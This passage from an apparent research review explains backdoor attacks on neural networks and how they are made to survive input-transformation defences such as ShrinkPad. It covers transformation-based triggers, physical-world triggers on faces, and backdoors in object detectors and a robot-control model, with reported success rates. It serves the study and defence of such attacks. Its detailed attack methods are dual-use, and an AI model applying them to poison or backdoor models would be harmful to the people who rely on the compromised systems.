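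Shrinking the image to half its size and enlarging it again reduced the attack success rate most on average, followed by blurring and sharpening. Both methods destroy fine detail without moving the trigger, so a defence can work by changing only the trigger's appearance. This adds to the limited evidence on appearance from Li and colleagues' own tests and weakens their case for relying on a change of location.

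Lite-BD builds on this result, but enlarges the image with a neural network that fills in plausible detail. In a test on 1,000 images with a 6×6 BadNets trigger, this step alone left an ASR of 4.0% and a poisoned accuracy of 91.9%. In Miah and Bi's main test, ShrinkPad left an ASR of 49.5% and a poisoned accuracy of 38.6% against the same attack. The trigger's size may be one reason. ShrinkPad-4 moves a trigger by at most four pixels, so a 6×6 square always overlaps its old position.

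No single transformation was best against every attack. ShrinkPad almost eliminated SIG, but shrinking and enlarging the image left SIG with an ASR of 95.3%. The same method left an ASR of 94.4% for LF, whose trigger is a smooth pattern across the whole image. Lite-BD therefore has a second stage that removes one band of frequencies at a time and checks whether the predicted label changes.

### When the trigger is itself a transformation

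*BATT* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea behind the defence into an attack. Its trigger is a rotation of the whole image by 16 degrees counterclockwise, or a shift of six pixels to the right, rather than a pattern. Three of the four authors, including Yiming Li, had also worked on the original paper.

The attacker rotates 5% of the training images by exactly 16 degrees and gives them the target label. The attacker also rotates the other images by random angles of up to 10 degrees either way but keeps their true labels, because the model might otherwise learn to treat any rotation as the trigger. In the version that uses a shift as the trigger, the attacker shifts the other images by up to three pixels. Both versions had an ASR above 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Other angles and shifts worked much less well, though some close to the chosen value still had a fairly high ASR.

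ShrinkPad can't remove a rotation trigger, because an image rotated by 16 degrees is still rotated by 16 degrees after it is shrunk and moved. This explains the attack success rate (ASR) of 100% that Chen, Shao and colleagues found on both of their datasets. The attacker needs more control over the training data than in BadNets, because they have to alter the clean images as well as add poisoned ones.

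Flip might do better than ShrinkPad here. It turns a counterclockwise rotation into a clockwise one and a shift to the right into a shift to the left, and the attacker didn't link either result to the target label. Flip would fail if the training program also flipped images at random, since the model would then learn to link both directions to the target label. Xu and colleagues tested neither Flip nor ShrinkPad against their attack.

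## Can a backdoor be trained to survive these changes, and does it work in front of a camera?

If keeping a trigger in a fixed position during training makes it fragile, an attacker can vary the trigger then. Li and colleagues did this by randomly transforming the poisoned images. They mark the enhanced attacks with a plus sign, as in BadNets+.

### Training on transformed triggers

The goal of training becomes

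minimise over w: the average over θ of { the average of L(C(x; w), y) over all pairs (x, y) in T_θ(D_poisoned) ∪ D_benign }

T is a transformation with settings θ, such as whether to flip the image and how far to shrink it. The inner average is the ordinary backdoor objective with transformed poisoned images. The outer average covers all the settings because the attacker doesn't know which transformation a user will apply. The attacker only chooses a maximum size for each transformation. In the experiments, T was a random left-right flip followed by ShrinkPad, which shrank the image by up to four pixels.

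Computing the outer average exactly would mean training on every version of every poisoned image. Li and colleagues draw one random setting per poisoned image, which works because different images get different settings. There are 55 ways (1 + 4 + 9 + 16 + 25) to shrink an image by zero to four pixels and place it in the frame, or 110 with flips. With a quarter of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about 12,500 images are spread across those 110 versions, so the model trains on dozens of examples of each.

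How much control the attacker needs depends on when they draw the transformation settings. If each image keeps one setting throughout training, an attacker who can only supply data can transform the images beforehand. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* describes drawing a setting for each image "in each time", which suggests a new draw whenever the image comes up in training. The attacker must control the training program to do that. The *BackdoorBox* toolbox, which calls the attack PhysicalBA, lists it among attacks that require control of the whole training process.

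### How well the enhanced attacks work

The table shows the ASR with no defence and under ShrinkPad-4.

| Attack | VGG-19, no defence | VGG-19, ShrinkPad-4 | ResNet-34, no defence | ResNet-34, ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 1.5% |
| BadNets+ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blended | 100% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Blended+ | 99.9% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Label-consistent | 95.6% | 3.7% | 98.7% | 4.8% |
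| Label-consistent+ | 86.0% | 90.9% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

BadNets+ also kept an ASR of 100% under Flip. The enhancement weakened only the label-consistent attack, whose ASR without a defence fell from 95.6% to 86.0% on VGG-19. Li and colleagues attribute this to too few poisoned images. The attack poisoned 1,250 images, which is a quarter of the "deer" class and a tenth of the number poisoned in BadNets+. Their other results fit this explanation, since widening the range of transformations weakened label-consistent+ but not the other two attacks. They didn't test it directly by poisoning more images.

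ShrinkPad-4 raised the ASR of label-consistent+ on both networks. Most of the triggers in the attack's training images had been shrunk, so the model may have learned the shrunken triggers better than the original.

The experiment needed a control because ShrinkPad leaves a black border around the image. If only poisoned images had borders in training, the model could learn to classify any image with a black border as "deer". Applying ShrinkPad would then add a working trigger to every image, and the ASR would be high even if the square did nothing. Li and colleagues transformed the clean images too and kept their true labels, so that a border did not predict "deer".

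This makes it much more likely that the square itself causes the high ASR. However, the attack they measured requires more control over the training data than the one in the formula, which transforms only the poisoned images. An attacker who left the clean images unchanged might create a model that labels any shrunken image "deer", and a user who tried ShrinkPad would soon notice.

The enhanced attacks are robust only within the range of transformations used in training. When the user shrank images by more than four pixels, the ASR fell sharply. Li and colleagues conclude that a user should shrink images by more than the attacker's maximum. But the user doesn't know that maximum, and shrinking images further also lowers clean accuracy.

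Widening the range weakens the attack less. Against ShrinkPad-4, the ASR rose from about zero to almost 100% as the attacker's maximum approached four pixels. For BadNets+ and Blended+, it stayed near 100% at larger maximums.

### A conflicting result

Chen, Shao and colleagues included PhysicalBA in their comparison of defences and found it much less robust. ShrinkPad reduced its ASR from 99.99% to 13.67% on CIFAR-10, and from 99.80% to 56.73% on 50 classes of ImageNet. The enhancement made almost no difference on CIFAR-10, where ordinary BadNets had an ASR of 13.37% under the same defence, but it helped a lot on the ImageNet classes, where BadNets had an ASR of only 2.65%.

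They used *BackdoorBox* with the attack's default settings and poisoned 10% of the training images. The toolbox's example for PhysicalBA differs from the original attack. The example varies brightness and contrast, rotates images by up to 10 degrees, shifts them by up to 10% of their width and height, and shrinks them to 80–90% of their size.

Even if these were the settings, they don't explain the CIFAR-10 result. ShrinkPad-4 scales a CIFAR-10 image to 87.5% of its size and moves its centre by at most two pixels, and the training range includes shifts of about three, so the trigger should have survived. A shortage of poisoned images probably isn't the reason either, because 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, four times as many as label-consistent+ had.

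The trigger's frequent failure is more puzzling because the PhysicalBA networks otherwise coped well with shrunken images. ShrinkPad lowered clean accuracy by 3.7 points for the PhysicalBA model on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.7 for the BadNets model, and didn't lower it on the ImageNet classes (71.64% before, 71.80% after).

One possible cause is that the test images had already gone through the training transformations. ShrinkPad-4 would then shrink them a second time, to between 70% and 79% of their original size, which is outside the training range. This is only a guess, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Yiming Li is an author of both papers, so the disagreement is within one research group.

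A trigger that survives being moved is still vulnerable to defences that remove it. BDMAE, which repaints parts of the image, cut the ASR of PhysicalBA to 3.76% on CIFAR-10 and 8.98% on the ImageNet classes, but it also reduced clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes by 13 points.

### Printed images in front of a camera

In a physical attack, a camera photographs a trigger on a real object or a print, and the camera's distance and angle change the trigger's position, size and shape. Li and colleagues expected the enhanced attack to work under these conditions because a print photographed from further away is smaller and has something else around it, much like an image after ShrinkPad.

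They printed CIFAR-10 test images with the trigger and photographed the prints from near and far. They also photographed a few subjects unlike anything in the training set, again with the trigger. The BadNets+ model labelled every photo shown in the paper as "deer", while the BadNets model gave none of them that label.

This shows that a backdoor can survive printing and photographing, but not how often it does. Li and colleagues don't state how many pictures they took or give a success rate. Their print test varied only the distance, and the trigger was part of the printed picture, so it could not shift relative to the object. A static backdoor can also work with a camera if someone carefully lines up the trigger, as in Pasquini and Böhme's webcam test.

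### Everyday objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, ran a much larger test on face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, and 2,670 of these included one of seven trigger objects on or near the face. They then retrained the last layers of three existing face-recognition networks, with trigger photographs making up a quarter of the training set. The table shows the ASR averaged over ten targets, one for each volunteer.

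| Object | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Temporary tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Temporary tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Earrings were the trigger that clearly failed. Their ASR was low on two networks, and on DenseNet, where it was higher, clean accuracy fell to 63%. Wenger and colleagues traced the problem to the earrings' location. When they digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face and retrained VGG16, the ASR rose from 69% to 99%. When they moved the sunglasses and the bandana to the neck, their ASRs fell to 81% and 72%.

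Maps of the image regions that mattered most to the model also showed that it relied on the face, even when the trigger was an earring. The training method may have contributed, because the networks had originally learned to recognise faces, and retraining only the last layers gave them little chance to learn new features for the edge of the picture.

Unlike Li and colleagues, who moved the trigger after training to produce their heat map, Wenger and colleagues retrained the model for every new position, so their location tests measured where a trigger is easy to learn.

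These triggers varied across the training images, so their high success rates are consistent with the finding that static triggers are fragile. Wenger and colleagues took the photographs indoors and outdoors against different backgrounds, and an object on a person's face varies a little from picture to picture. The training program then flipped the images, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to 10%. Li and colleagues' enhancement is similar, but here the attacker only supplied photographs, and the ordinary training program transformed them. Wenger and colleagues did not train a model without these transformations, so their study can't show how much the transformations helped.

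An attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the object. In another test, Wenger and colleagues digitally added sunglasses or a bandana to the training pictures, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as well as the digital ones. The bandana also had an ASR of 95% on faces taken from videos in a setting that was not in the training data.

This tolerance has a drawback for the attacker, because similar objects can activate the backdoor by accident. Wenger and colleagues tested the bandana models on 26 other accessories, such as scarves, masks and headbands. More than half activated the backdoor over 50% of the time.

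The sunglasses models had fewer false alarms, apparently because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in their clean photographs. When the researchers removed those three people and retrained, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses they tried activated the backdoor every time. The model seems to learn a trigger only as precisely as the clean images require. Adding correctly labelled photographs of people in other bandanas greatly reduced the false alarms but did not eliminate them.

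### Difficult angles, distances and lighting

In *Robust Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Real Physical World* (2021), Xue, He and colleagues objected that Wenger and colleagues had tested only ideal conditions, with people facing the camera at a suitable distance. The objection is partly fair. Wenger and colleagues describe their pictures as mostly straight-on, well-lit headshots, although they did vary the setting.

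Xue and colleagues photographed real triggers and compared models trained with and without transformations, a comparison missing from both earlier studies. When transformations were used, each poisoned image had a 50% chance in every training round of being randomly changed in size, viewing angle, rotation and brightness, with noise added. They used VGGFace, a face-recognition network, and 100 people from a collection of YouTube videos. The table gives the average ASR. "Simple" means close to ideal conditions, and "complex" means a mixture of difficult ones.

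| Trigger | Simple, without transformations | Simple, with | Complex, without | Complex, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black square on forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Black triangle | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Black square on chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

The results under simple conditions agree with Wenger and colleagues' high success rates. Under complex conditions, the ordinary attack almost always failed, but the transformations restored most of its success. This recovery, reported by a separate group, is the best evidence here that Li and colleagues' idea works with a camera.

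The samples were small, with 20 photographs per setting and five repeats, each with a different target person. With the square on the forehead, the ASR of the transformed attack under complex conditions ranged from 65% to 90% across the repeats. This variation is too small to explain the gap of more than 60 points, but the exact success rate is uncertain. The averages combine all the difficult conditions, so they don't show whether angle, distance or lighting did most to stop the ordinary attack.

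Xue and colleagues emphasise that 50 poisoned images, 0.5% of the training set, were enough. In a test with one target person, the attack with that many images had a success rate of 90% under complex conditions, compared with 15% without transformations. Adding more poisoned images did not make the attack without transformations effective.

The attacker needs control of the training as well as this small number of images, because the attack changes the images again in every round. Someone who could only supply 50 fixed images would cover far fewer combinations of angle, size and lighting.

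### Object detectors and robots

Recent work suggests that object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it, are also sensitive to the trigger's location. In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a detector called DETR on pictures 640 pixels wide, with a digital trigger in the top-left corner that made the detector label every object "person". They then tested the trigger at 144 positions across the image. For triggers between 10 and 40 pixels wide, the average ASR was only about 4%.

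Small moves reduced the ASR less, especially for large triggers. Within the 80×80-pixel area at the top left, the average ASR was 12.8% for a 10-pixel trigger and 51.3% for a 50-pixel one. A large trigger still overlaps much of its old position after a small move, which may be why its ASR stays higher.

Changing the trigger's size also lowered the ASR. A 50-pixel trigger had an ASR of 87% at its training size, about 70% when enlarged to 100 pixels and less than 10% when reduced to 10. Pasquini and Böhme had earlier found that shrinking a trigger also reduced the ASR more than enlarging it did on faces.

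Liu and colleagues also alternated the trigger between two positions in training. This raised the average ASR over the whole image from 5.9% to between 17.4% and 47.4%, depending on the positions, but the trigger still worked mainly near those positions. The result is further evidence for both Li and colleagues' approach and its main limitation, from a different task and kind of network.

The effect of location also depends on the attacker's goal. In a larger test with BadNets triggers, attacks that relabelled every object succeeded 85.2% of the time with the trigger at its training position, but only 4.5% on average across the image. Attacks that made the detector report objects that weren't there succeeded 100% of the time at the training position and 58.3% on average elsewhere.

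Liu and colleagues' own attack uses pictures of a mug from several angles, at random sizes and positions. They report 70.81% better success across positions than earlier attacks when tested on six attack goals. As in Xue and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls the training.

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used triggers such as an upturned cup or an open drawer to attack a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It reports high success rates in tests that included a real robot arm. Such a trigger has no fixed pixel pattern, so the model has to recognise the state of an object. The attacker again needs more than the ability to supply data, because the method changes the training objective during fine-tuning.
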